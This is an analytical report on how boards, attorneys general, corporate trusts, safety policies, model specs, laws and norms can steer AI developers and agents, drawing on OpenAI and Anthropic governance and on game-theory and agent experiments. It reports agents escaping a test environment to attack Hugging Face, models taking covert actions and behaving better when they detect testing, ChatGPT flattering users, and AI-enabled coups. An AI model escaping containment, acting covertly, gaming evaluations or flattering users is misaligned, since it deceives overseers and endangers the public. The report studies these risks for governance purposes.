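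Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after his wife, Daniela Amodei, had co-founded a competitor. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the same year and later voted to dismiss Altman. It is unclear whether the grant led to that vote, because OpenAI's board chose Toner and she might have been a candidate without it.

Outsiders can see little of what Karnofsky achieved in the meantime. A director may persuade colleagues to discuss a risk they would have ignored, or may vote for a plan that would have passed without him, and the minutes would look much the same. During his term OpenAI created its for-profit arm and signed its deal with Microsoft, but outsiders can't tell whether he improved the terms. There is almost no evidence for estimating s in this case.

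### Leaving to found Anthropic

The competitor was Anthropic. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that its founders quit OpenAI in 2020 and have at times departed from other companies' practices to pursue their own view of AI safety. Seven of them, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, started Anthropic in 2021 as a frontier developer so that they could study the most capable models and show other companies that a careful developer could also compete.

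By November 2026, Anthropic was slightly ahead of OpenAI. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* gives an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion for Anthropic's initial public offering. The seven employees who left OpenAI would hardly have had as much control over a leading model if they had stayed as they have now.

The founders may also have made the race closer, and they depend on winning it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, his reading of the company's share prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. He finds that the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. AI improving AI is the feedback loop most likely to let one developer pull far ahead. The founders have more control over how this happens than they would have had as employees, but much less freedom to decide against it.

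OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed Anthropic's example, publishing policies for managing dangerous capabilities within eight months of Anthropic's first one in September 2023. Governments were pressing all three companies to publish such policies, so it is hard to tell how much Anthropic influenced the others. The departures also changed OpenAI, which lost several of its most safety-minded senior staff three years before its board needed employees' support.

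### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Their legal position was about as strong as anyone trying to steer an AI company could hope for. The nonprofit's board controlled the for-profit arm, answered to no shareholders, and could remove the chief executive by a simple majority.

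Altman was back within five days. Microsoft offered jobs to him and to any colleagues who followed, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many of them had been about to sell shares at a valuation of around $86 billion. The chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, also signed, although he had voted for the dismissal and, as he later testified in Musk's lawsuit, had compiled a long memo of complaints about Altman. Sutskever and two of the other three directors who had voted to remove Altman lost their seats.

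The OpenAI board's firing of Sam Altman doesn't clearly show whether a board can stop a dangerous project. According to OpenAI's summary, a law firm that reviewed the events for the new board concluded that trust had broken down and that worries about product safety or the pace of development hadn't prompted the firing. The directors also gave so little explanation that employees had few reasons to side with them. A board that could point to a specific danger might have done better.

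Still, the outcome exposes a weakness in formal control of an AI company. Most of OpenAI's value lay in its employees, who could leave, and its main investor had the computers they needed to continue their work elsewhere. The directors could wreck the company but could not run it against the wishes of nearly everyone in it. Anybody who hopes to influence a developer through its board needs allies among the staff before a crisis begins.

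### What two attorneys general obtained

OpenAI next proposed a restructuring under which the nonprofit would no longer oversee the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024. She had standing because, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. After she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, intervened, OpenAI dropped the plan. It kept the nonprofit in charge and turned the business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit.

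In October 2025 both officials agreed not to object, in return for commitments that OpenAI set out with Bonta in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The nonprofit must give Bonta 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission, or a move of headquarters out of California.

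These terms are more precise than anything Musk or Open Philanthropy obtained, and a court can enforce them, but they are easier to get around than they look. The nonprofit controls the company through a special class of shares, which its board may give up. Advance notice gives an attorney general time to object or sue, but no veto. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year later, notes that nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, so most of them oversee themselves. The review adds that OpenAI appointed Christiano as the second separate director in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes the critic Robert Weissman, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. Its one serious attempt to do so was the dismissal of Altman.

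In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bonta opened an investigation. Delaware also opened one and subpoenaed OpenAI, a year after approving its new structure (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). On 16 November, California sued both OpenAI's nonprofit and the company.

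The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper containment, and that it has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot" and promised stronger safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Its spokesperson said the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major developer has found, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*.

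The power to halt a release was little use here because OpenAI had not released the models involved. But the safety committee also oversees how OpenAI develops models, so it could have demanded better containment beforehand. The agreement also promised Bonta regular meetings and timely information, yet he complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts and redacted letters. He is suing under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which apply to other businesses too.

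OpenAI's restructuring is the clearest case in which outsiders changed what a leading developer did. They could do so because OpenAI's founders had set it up as a nonprofit ten years earlier. That choice gave two state officials a say in OpenAI's decisions that they don't have in Google's or Meta's, and they kept it even after the founders no longer agreed about what OpenAI was for.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

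Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but its founders didn't think that was enough. Anthropic explained that this form allows directors to put the public's interest ahead of profit without making them answer to the public. Its remedy was the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. They hold a special share that lets them elect some of its directors, and the proportion was to grow over time, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

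Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before it sold shares to the public, describes the Trust's power to elect and remove a majority of the board. On most other matters, the seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes through a single share, which they direct by majority vote. Four of them can therefore decide these matters even if every other shareholder disagrees.

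That protects the company well against investors. It may need the protection, because The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expects it to spend its first years on the stock market asking them for patience while it burns billions of dollars. It is less clear that the Trust could restrain the founders. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trustees can't dismiss Dario Amodei directly and would have to elect directors willing to do it. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), one of the Trust's four seats on the seven-member board was vacant in early October. If the remaining directors had split three to three, the chief executive would have had the deciding vote.

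Mowshowitz also concludes that the founders and employees, acting together, can overrule the Trust. Anthropic's staff would have a vote, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to reverse their board's decision. This guards against foolish or corrupt trustees, but the Trust can't stop a plan that the founders and staff both want. He thinks the Trust serves good corporate governance more than AI safety. Its members include Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank, and from October the physicist Christopher Stubbs, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*.

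The trustees have not yet publicly clashed with the company's managers. That could mean that the trustees are weak, that managers avoid proposals the trustees would reject, or that everyone has agreed so far. The trustees should become more important if most of the founders leave, because the founders' special share will then disappear.

### The promise to pause

A change to Anthropic's safety policy gives a better idea of how commitments hold up under competition. The company promised in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, to pause the training of more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that promise with published safety goals and regular risk reports. Semafor and the newsletter *Transformer* reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its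 competitors.

Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones set the pace. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023, when it made the promise. Since then, it had come to have more to lose by keeping the promise. The leading companies are weeks or months apart, so a company that pauses only when it has a significant lead will seldom have to pause. Mowshowitz finds the same position in the share prospectus, where Anthropic commits to letting outside evaluators work inside the company whatever others do, but to slowing down only if the whole industry does.

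The old policy did have some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter security and stronger filters against help with biological weapons when it released Claude Opus 4, because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached one of the policy's thresholds. These measures were a burden, but Anthropic could still compete under them, while the promise it dropped would have required it to stop competing for a time.

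The change is also modest evidence about how well the Trust can constrain Anthropic. The earlier policy required the board to consult the trustees before approving amendments, so they had a chance to object to this one. They may have agreed with it, and by Anthropic's reasoning they should have. But someone who joined the company because of its promise to pause would have found that neither the promise nor the Trust, which was meant to guard the company's mission, bound the company once competition became fierce. Only a constraint that also binds other developers could answer Anthropic's argument.

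### Writing a model's character

A few employees can influence models more directly than any director can, because they write the documents that describe how a model should behave, what it should refuse and whose instructions come first when they conflict. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec are two such documents. A sentence in one of them can affect every copy of a model, and so millions of conversations a day.

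A developer first has to train the model to follow its written principles. In a method that Anthropic published in 2022, a model drafts an answer, criticises the draft using a written principle and rewrites it, and the developer trains the model on the rewritten answers. In a second stage, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits the principles better, and further training rewards the kind it picks. Anthropic also has Claude generate texts about the constitution it published in January 2026, and conversations in which that constitution is relevant. OpenAI has used a related method on its reasoning models. It collects examples in which a model reasons through a request with the relevant rules in the prompt, then removes the rules and trains the model to produce the same reasoning without them. A second model that is given the rules then scores its answers.

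This can work very well on a narrow target. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research used the method to teach two models not to act covertly, for example by hiding information from the people they work for. The rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 model. The real improvement may be smaller, because the models also became more likely to recognise that they were being tested, and they behave better when they do.

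Models follow the documents less reliably where principles conflict. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values, such as fairness and profit, and gave them to twelve leading models. OpenAI's models were 5 to 13 times as likely to all break OpenAI's own rules on the requests where the twelve models disagreed most. Some rules were too vague to settle the case. The AI judges agreed only moderately about what counted as a violation, so even a careful author can't be sure that a model will read a sentence as intended.

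Other parts of training can also override the Model Spec. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users, even though the Spec explicitly tells models not to. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up ratings, a commercially useful signal, and later concluded that this had weakened the training that kept flattery in check.

A published document also may not apply to every model a company runs. Anthropic wrote its constitution for its general-purpose public models and exempts some specialised ones. Bonta's complaint alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards from the models it experiments on. If a company's most capable system is an internal one that does research, the published document may not describe the system that matters most. This is a particular problem for the part of Claude's constitution that bears most directly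 on concentrated power. Under that clause, Claude should refuse to help anyone seize illegitimate control, including Anthropic, but Anthropic also decides what to train into its internal models.

Whether the effect lasts in later models depends mostly on the company. Developers usually train a new base model for each generation and then shape it with the current version of the document, so a clause lasts as long as someone keeps it in and the training still works. Some character traits may also pass directly from one model to another. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a model to prefer owls and had it produce only lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists came to prefer owls too, but only if both had started from the same or a closely matched base model. Traits therefore stop passing this way when the base model changes. Later models can still learn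 from text that earlier ones wrote, including their reasoning about right and wrong, but they could learn an unnoticed flaw in the same way.

Both companies have released their documents for anyone to copy, so whichever developer wins could use them, as it could a published safety technique. Outsiders can occasionally contribute to the documents. In 2025 OpenAI compared the Model Spec with the views of about a thousand people around the world and changed some passages in response, though OpenAI decided which ones to change.

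## How laws and norms act on many agents, and where they fail

Everyone who managed to steer a single AI developer had some tie to it, such as a job, a board seat or legal authority over its nonprofit, but people can change a law or a norm without a tie to any particular company. Vinding claimed that people who do this can influence many agents at once, and two small games show how. Self-interested agents will choose differently if one option becomes worse for them, or if they come to expect others to behave differently. This is true whoever the agents are, so nobody has to know in advance which developer will lead.

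### A law changes the payoffs

Suppose two AI developers can each be careful (test a model thoroughly before release) or race to release first. The table gives one developer's payoffs in arbitrary units, and the other developer faces the same payoffs.

| Own choice | Other is careful | Other races |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 3 | 1 |
| Race | 4 | 2 |
| Race, with an expected penalty of 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

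Without a penalty, each developer gets one more point by racing than by being careful, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 2 points each, although they would get 3 each if both were careful. If a campaigner persuaded only one of them to be careful, that developer would lose one point and its rival would gain two.

Any expected penalty above 1 makes care the better choice, again whatever the other does. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it. If inspectors catch a quarter of the racers, the fine must exceed 4, which is everything a lone racer gains. If they catch half, the fine only needs to exceed 2. Better inspection can therefore substitute for larger fines, and sometimes it is the only option, because a company can't pay more than it owns.

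Both developers are better off under this law. If it works, neither pays the fine, and each gets 3 instead of 2. So a company can sincerely ask for a rule that it doesn't follow voluntarily.

That changes if one developer is in a country without the law. The domestic developer faces an expected penalty of 1.5 for racing, so it is careful and gets 1, while the foreign one races and gets 4. The domestic developer did better without any law, so it has good reason to lobby against this one or move abroad.

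In *Transaction Costs, Institutions, and Economic Performance*, North called institutions "the rules of the game in a society". He wrote in his 1991 article that they work by helping to determine which activities are feasible and profitable. In his Nobel lecture, he counted enforcement as part of an institution, and an example on the economics website Econlib (2006) shows why. Drivers on the Beltway, the ring road around Washington, would be shocked to get a ticket for going 5 miles an hour over the limit when everyone else is going 15 over. The fine may be large, but the chance of paying it at that speed is close to zero, so drivers follow a higher limit than the posted one.

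### A norm changes what people expect

In the second game, being careful means letting rivals test a new model for dangerous flaws before its release, and testing theirs in return. A careful developer gets 4 if the other is careful too. If the other races, the careful one loses customers, learns nothing and gets 0. A developer that races gets 3 whatever the other does.

The best choice now depends on what a developer expects the others to do. If it expects a share x of them to be careful, care is worth 4x on average, which beats the 3 it would get from racing only if x is more than 75%. If everyone expects care, everyone is careful and gets 4, whereas if everyone expects racing, everyone races and gets 3. Neither pattern needs enforcement, because no developer gains by departing from it alone.

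Game theorists call such a stable pattern an equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a tradition, which includes the philosophers David Lewis and Edna Ullmann-Margalit, that treats conventions and norms as equilibria. The economist Thomas Schelling described norms as clusters of self-fulfilling expectations. For example, a student who leaves a bag on a cafeteria seat while fetching lunch expects to find the seat still free, and usually does, even though no law reserves it.

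The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri adds that people who follow a social norm prefer to do so only under certain conditions. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Norms in the Wild* separates two kinds of expectation behind this preference: empirical expectations about what others will do, and normative expectations about what others think people ought to do. A developer may know that its rivals approve of shared testing and still race because it doubts they do any. A campaign for a norm may therefore need to publish evidence of what companies do, as well as arguments for the norm.

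Norms that depend on expectations about others' behavior can collapse quickly. Suppose ten developers play the testing game, each with a randomly chosen partner. If two are known to race, each of the other eight has seven careful developers among its nine possible partners, or 78%, and being careful is still the better choice. If a third starts racing, each of the remaining seven has six careful partners out of nine, or 67%, and racing becomes the better choice for all of them. Experimenters have produced tipping points in groups of people, but the threshold here depends on the game's invented payoffs.

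A bad norm can be as stable as a good one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many norms persist although they are inefficient and widely unpopular. For example, ten AI developers may all race each other even though they all wish that they didn't.

Laws and norms can also support each other. In the testing game, an expected penalty of 0.5 for racing lowers the threshold from 75% to 62.5%. A penalty above 3 makes care the best choice regardless of what developers expect others to do. Once everybody is careful, the government could repeal that penalty without restarting the race, whereas repeal in the racing game would restart it immediately. But social disapproval can make even the racing game depend on expectations. If being shunned by careful developers lowers a racer's payoff by 1.5, and racers don't shun one another, then care is best for anyone who expects more than two-thirds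 of the others to be careful.

Nobody has measured these payoffs for real AI companies. Anthropic's position is that it will slow down only if the whole industry does. A company in the testing game would say this, but one in the racing game might say it too, while planning to race once the others had slowed down. Outsiders can't easily tell which game a company is in, and relying on a norm is much riskier if some companies are in the racing game.

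Societal values can change behaviour without a fine or an expectation. Suppose a developer in the racing game gives its rival's payoff a fraction a of the weight it gives its own. Against a careful rival, care is worth 3 + 3a and racing 4 + a. Against a racing rival, care is worth 1 + 4a and racing 2 + 2a. Care is better in both cases if a is above one half. That is a lot of concern for a competitor, though concern for everyone else a dangerous model could harm might have the same effect. The weakness of relying on values alone is that a conscientious developer facing a ruthless one gets 1 while its rival gets 4. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that this kind of competition could select for the least conscientious companies and countries.

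### Hanson's case for law

In *Prefer Law to Values*, Robin Hanson (2009) argued that people worried too much about the values of future machines and too little about the law. He was responding to a workshop where about two dozen experts had mostly agreed that future robots must have the right values. He compared the problem to choosing a country to move to, which few people would do by reading surveys of the inhabitants' values. They would want people they already knew, goods they could afford, and protection from theft and violence. He argued that they should judge immigrants similarly, mainly by whether they are productive and obey the law. He allowed for exceptions, such as immigrants who might vote to overturn that law or be unhappy enough to revolt.

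Hanson divided the future into two periods. In the first, while machines are not vastly more capable than people, the two can trade and need a law that both accept for settling disputes. In the second, humans will have few skills to sell. They will be like retirees in a foreign country, living on what they own and needing their neighbours to respect their property. He expected this to go well if the machines kept the peace with humans by the same law they used among themselves, because a machine that weakened property rights to rob humans would then put its own property at risk.

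That condition is the weak point, because a legal system can protect most owners well and still exclude one group, particularly one with little to offer and no means of resisting. European settlers in North America, for example, enforced property rights among themselves while they took land from its Indigenous inhabitants.

One commenter objected that engineers who can build machines to obey the law can also give them other values, such as non-violence, so there is no need to choose between laws and values. Another reader, who largely agreed with Hanson, still preferred rules because outsiders can check them. An inspector can find out whether a company gave its workers toilet breaks, but can hardly find out whether its decisions about breaks were the best possible by some agreed set of values. Most people will depend on AI systems they didn't build and can't examine, so a simple promise they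 can verify may be worth more to them than a developer's assurance that its model is good. The same reader accepted that values would matter most if the first powerful AI left only its programmer with a say.

But rules that are easy to check are often easy to get around, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that advanced AI will be very good at finding loopholes. An AI that obeyed the letter of the law and cared about nothing else would be hard to live alongside, so law reduces the need for AI to have good values but doesn't remove it.

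### Why dependence on others may improve motives

Another of Hanson's commenters argued that fair markets existed only where people had stopped elites from cheating, and that nobody could stop a singleton from cheating. In *AI, centralization, and the One Ring*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) compares a single dominant AI project to the ring in Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, which lets its owner dominate everyone else and corrupts whoever uses it. The essay is deliberately one-sided, and he acknowledges that several competing projects might find it harder to agree on safety standards.

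His explanation of corruption begins with ordinary people, who want some good things and some selfish ones. Others reward them when they are considerate and punish them when they aren't. Because people can partly see each other's motives, faking good ones takes effort and often fails, so many find it easier to acquire them. Someone with enough power escapes this pressure, because others can no longer punish them. People also stop telling them unwelcome truths. Those who were willing to do wrong to gain power are also more likely to have it, and they may have learned to justify each step to themselves.

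If he is right, dependence on others changes the payoffs in the racing game and also raises a, the weight that each player gives to the other's result. He applies the same reasoning to organisations and concludes that three leading projects would be considerably safer than one. They would have to compete for customers, and the AI they sold would make the rest of the world harder to dominate. Customers could demand evidence that the systems weren't secretly loyal to their makers. If one project behaved badly, the other two could punish it. But the three might also collude, which would again leave the world facing something close to a single power.

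Cotton-Barratt says he reached this account partly by thinking it through and partly by asking language models about existing theories, so it is a hypothesis. It also depends on what the surrounding society rewards. Officials who depend on the approval of a cruel society may become more cruel. An AI model acquires its dispositions in training, where public approval affects it only through the developer. When OpenAI rewarded ChatGPT for users' thumbs-up ratings, it learned to flatter them. The argument is therefore stronger for the people who run AI companies than for the systems they build.

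### Agents too powerful to punish

Fines and disapproval work only on agents that others can still hurt. A system with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore a court, and the prospect of gaining that advantage weakens the law even before any system has it.

Suppose that racing against a careful rival now brings a 10% chance of decisive power, worth 100, after which nobody can collect a fine. Otherwise the racer gets 4 as before, minus any fine, and inspectors still catch a quarter of racers. For care to be the better choice, the fine must satisfy

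0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × (4 − 0.25 × fine) < 3,

which requires a fine of more than 47. Even with certain detection, it would have to be almost 12. If the company owns less than that, no fine will deter it, and the law has to prevent the attempt, for example by putting inspectors inside the company or controlling who can buy large numbers of chips.

The best defense of institutions is that they act before anyone has decisive power. Company law affects who runs an AI developer, elections affect who runs its government, and safety rules affect how it trains its models. This influence is c in the earlier calculation. But institutional work may count for nothing if it isn't finished before someone gains decisive power.

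*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* explains why some agreements are only possible early. Before the United States and China know which of them would win a race to superintelligence, each might promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. A guaranteed 20% of the world's resources may be worth more to a country than a 20% chance of getting all of them.

Suppose the value of a share is proportional to the square root of its size, so a quarter of the total is worth half as much as the whole. A country with a 50% chance of winning should then accept any guaranteed share above 25%. If both countries have that chance, half of the total is left to bargain over. If one has a 90% chance, it will demand at least 81% while the other will accept as little as 1%, leaving 18%. At 99% to 1%, only about 2% is left. A deal remains possible in theory, but even a small cost or misjudgement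 could prevent it.

The winner also has to keep the promise when nobody can force it to. The paper suggests that AI systems might one day enforce treaties in ways both sides could verify, including by limiting what each side's automated army can do. No such system exists, and a permanently enforced treaty could bind both countries to terms they later regret.

### Institutions that no longer need people

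The games also assume that someone will impose the penalty. Judges, inspectors and police have reasons for doing their jobs, and governments have reasons for employing them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that many of those reasons depend on human labour, which AI could replace.

"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two ways in which people keep economies, cultures and states roughly in line with what they want. One is explicit action, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. The other is implicit and, according to the paper, may matter more. Firms mostly serve human wants because humans have the money, and most humans have money because firms need their work. In the United States, workers receive about 60% of national income, a share that has stayed stable for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy.

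States also depend on people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and Kulveit and colleagues cite historical work that traces public education and wider political rights partly to this dependence. If AI ended it, elections might continue, but politicians might rely on AI to draft laws that neither they nor the voters understood. All of this could happen if each firm and government adopted AI because its competitors did, even if no machine rebelled and no company pulled ahead.

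The closest existing example is the rentier state, which gets its income from oil or similar sources instead of taxing its people. Its citizens tend to be less involved in politics, and its rulers can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. The comparison supports the argument only in part, since Norway was a stable democracy before it found large amounts of oil and has remained one. Pensioners in many countries also keep their votes and incomes after they stop working, but they live among workers who expect to grow old themselves. A society in which hardly anyone works would not have that support.

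The obvious remedies can move the problem elsewhere. A government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. Citizens would then depend on the state for their income, but the state would no longer depend on their taxes, which would give it new power over them. Kulveit and colleagues also propose compulsory human oversight of important decisions, limits on what AI systems may own, and norms against AI that acts without enough accountability. They expect these measures to be mostly stopgaps. The more a rule reduces wealth, the more companies gain by evading it, and countries that refuse to give up any wealth may become the most powerful, like the foreign developer that gets 4 in the racing game.

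Their argument counts equally against the single-system strategy. An AI that does exactly what its owner asks still replaces workers, and a perfectly obedient police robot takes the place of an officer who could have refused an order. They say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. They propose first measuring it, for instance by tracking AI's share of the economy and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. Legislators could at least use these measurements to see whether their constituents were losing influence while those constituents could still vote for change.

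### Rules that come too late

Even an otherwise effective law may come too late. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI will compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, and illustrates the difficulty by imagining the events of the past century happening ten times as fast. The Manhattan Project would have begun in October 1926, the first bomb would have fallen on Hiroshima three months later, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours.

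The danger is that human thought, elections and negotiations don't automatically speed up when research does. The paper compares this to living through the whole century's changes while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. During a treaty negotiation that takes four years, technology would advance by about as much as it does in forty years at today's pace.

The paper accepts that a superintelligent AI could later design better institutions for some problems, but a group that seized power using a less capable AI would control the later one too. New institutions can also take years to set up, however good the advice, and most of the people in office during an intelligence explosion will be those who were chosen by voters and boards before it.

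It therefore recommends starting now, particularly on rules for autonomous weapons and outer space, where early precedents could last. The last major space treaty has stayed in force, effectively unchanged, for nearly sixty years. Governments could also give officials secure access to the best AI models and training in how to use them, so that the state can keep pace with the companies it regulates.

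A serious drawback of early rules is that lawmakers may regulate the wrong thing. A law written in 2023 for models that answer at once might have missed the reasoning models of the following year. The paper's partial solution is a conditional agreement that takes effect when a specified event occurs. For example, restrictions on claiming resources in space might apply once the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. Governments could also agree in advance that an intelligence explosion has begun once AI does half of the work of machine-learning researchers. Legislators would not have to predict the date or the technology, but somebody would have to measure the trigger honestly, and the companies with the relevant figures would have a reason to dispute them.

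### A state strong enough to restrain companies

A government with the power to inspect AI companies, stop their training runs and take over their models could use those powers for itself. In nonplus's estimate, more than half of the risk of a takeover by a few people involves heads of government. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that leaders already in office could use an automated army to seize full control, which it calls a "self-coup". 80,000 Hours adds that people in authority may remove safeguards that become inconvenient.

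Safety rules can also favour the companies that already lead. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the technology entrepreneur Andy Konwinski (2026) accepts that cyberattacks and biological weapons are serious dangers, but complains that a few private companies are coming to decide, in the name of safety, who can work at the frontier. He wants a research commons with enough resources to compete with them. If a licence cost $50 million, a company worth a trillion dollars could easily pay for it but a university laboratory could not, so even a well-meant law could reduce the number of developers.

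Rules should restrain companies without giving one office control over all of them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries, and keeping frontier AI available to many parties. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* also recommends sharing capabilities broadly, but warns that wide access to powerful AI is dangerous too. It would be hard to give universities a model that helps them defend computer networks without also helping attackers.

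Even a well-designed division of power needs people to defend it, and the testing game suggests one way they could fail even if almost all of them wanted to. Officials who would refuse an illegal order if most of their colleagues did may all obey because each expects the others to. With human officials, a few unexpected public refusals may change what the rest expect. In an army that ran on copies of a single model, the copies would probably all obey or all refuse, depending on their training.

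That makes the training of military AI a constitutional question. 80,000 Hours recommends safeguards against AI systems taking part in coups, and inspections for secret loyalties. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* asks what a model instructed to obey both the US Constitution and the president should do if the president orders something that may be unconstitutional. Its developer has to decide how sure the model must be before it refuses, weighing the risk that it obstructs a legitimate government against the risk that it helps to overthrow one. The inspectors who check the training would also need protection from dismissal by the president, who could otherwise replace them with people willing to approve a model that always obeys.

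## Experiments with people and AI agents under shared rules

Some officials would refuse an illegal order only if enough of their colleagues did too. Experimenters have measured this kind of threshold, but only in small groups doing artificial tasks. They have also tested, mostly on AI systems, whether groups follow a formal rule when every member would gain by breaking it.

### How large a minority can overturn a convention

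Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, a program paired the members of a group at random and showed both partners the same picture of a face. Each partner typed a name for the face, and both earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name, although people could see only their own and their partners' choices. The experimenters then added confederates who always used the same alternative name.

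In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25% of the population, an average of only 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the other five, confederates made up between 25% and 31%, and at least 72% of the other members adopted the new name. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

A quarter of a group can move the rest, even when people meet the old name three times out of four, because people respond to a limited number of recent encounters. A model in which each person picks the name that did best in roughly their last dozen rounds correctly predicted 80% of the choices. If a quarter of a person's partners use the new name, the chance that at least seven of the last twelve did is about 1 in 70. If 15% use it, the chance is about 1 in 1,500. Each person who switches makes the next switch more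 likely, so the change spreads when a quarter use the new name and dies out when 15% do.

The experiment's main weakness is that neither name was better or riskier than the other. In the testing game described earlier, a developer benefits from being careful only if more than three-quarters of the others are careful. A developer with the same memory would have to meet at least ten careful partners in twelve before care seemed worthwhile. If a quarter of developers were careful, the chance of that would be about 1 in 27,000. A committed quarter would therefore be unlikely to start a norm that puts developers at a disadvantage when they follow it alone. Centola and colleagues don't expect 25% to be a universal threshold either.

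### Conventions among language models

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran nearly the same game with AI agents. Each agent was a language model. Every round, a program gave it a record of its recent rounds and asked for a move. Groups usually had 24 copies of one model. The agents were paired, and each picked a letter from a list of ten, gaining 100 points if the two letters matched and losing 50 if they didn't. The experiment covered three of Meta's Llama models and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

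Groups settled on a single letter with all four models, and did so within about 15 rounds with three of them. The prompts didn't mention that the agents belonged to a group. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement.

The groups had preferences that their members did not have at the start. When the choice was between Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent with no history picked each about half the time, but groups of these agents tended to settle on M. This happened because of how the agents reacted to failure. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next in 85% of cases, but in the mirror-image situation it chose Q in only 45%. Testing a single agent without a history would not have revealed this bias.

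Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always played the other letter. Among Llama 3 agents, one such agent in a group of 48 (2%) was enough to overturn the weaker convention. Among Llama 2 agents, it took as much as 67% of the group. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the weaker convention without any such agents.

Promoting a norm among AI agents could therefore be very easy or nearly impossible, depending on the norm and the model. Developers have some influence even over norms they didn't write, because training determines how easily a norm catches on. But the letters had no consequences outside the game, the models are now old, and each group contained copies of only one model. Agents from several companies might have conflicting biases that cancel out, or might not agree at all.

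### A fishery with and without laws

Everyone in the naming games wants to agree, but in a commons, such as a lake that several people fish, each member gains by taking more than the lake can replace. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced a simulation called GovSim to test whether language models could manage a commons. Five agents, all copies of the same model, share a resource that regrows if they leave enough of it (*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, 2025). Most models exhausted the resource. Even the best model kept it going in fewer than 54% of runs, and the agents did much worse when they couldn't talk to each other.

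Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, put eight newer models from four companies in a similar fishery. Five agents fish for twelve rounds, and each needs seven units of fish a round. A full lake can replace 50 units a round and the group needs only 35, so nobody has to starve. Yet even with these newer models, only 52.5% of the 40 runs without laws lasted all twelve rounds with nobody starving.

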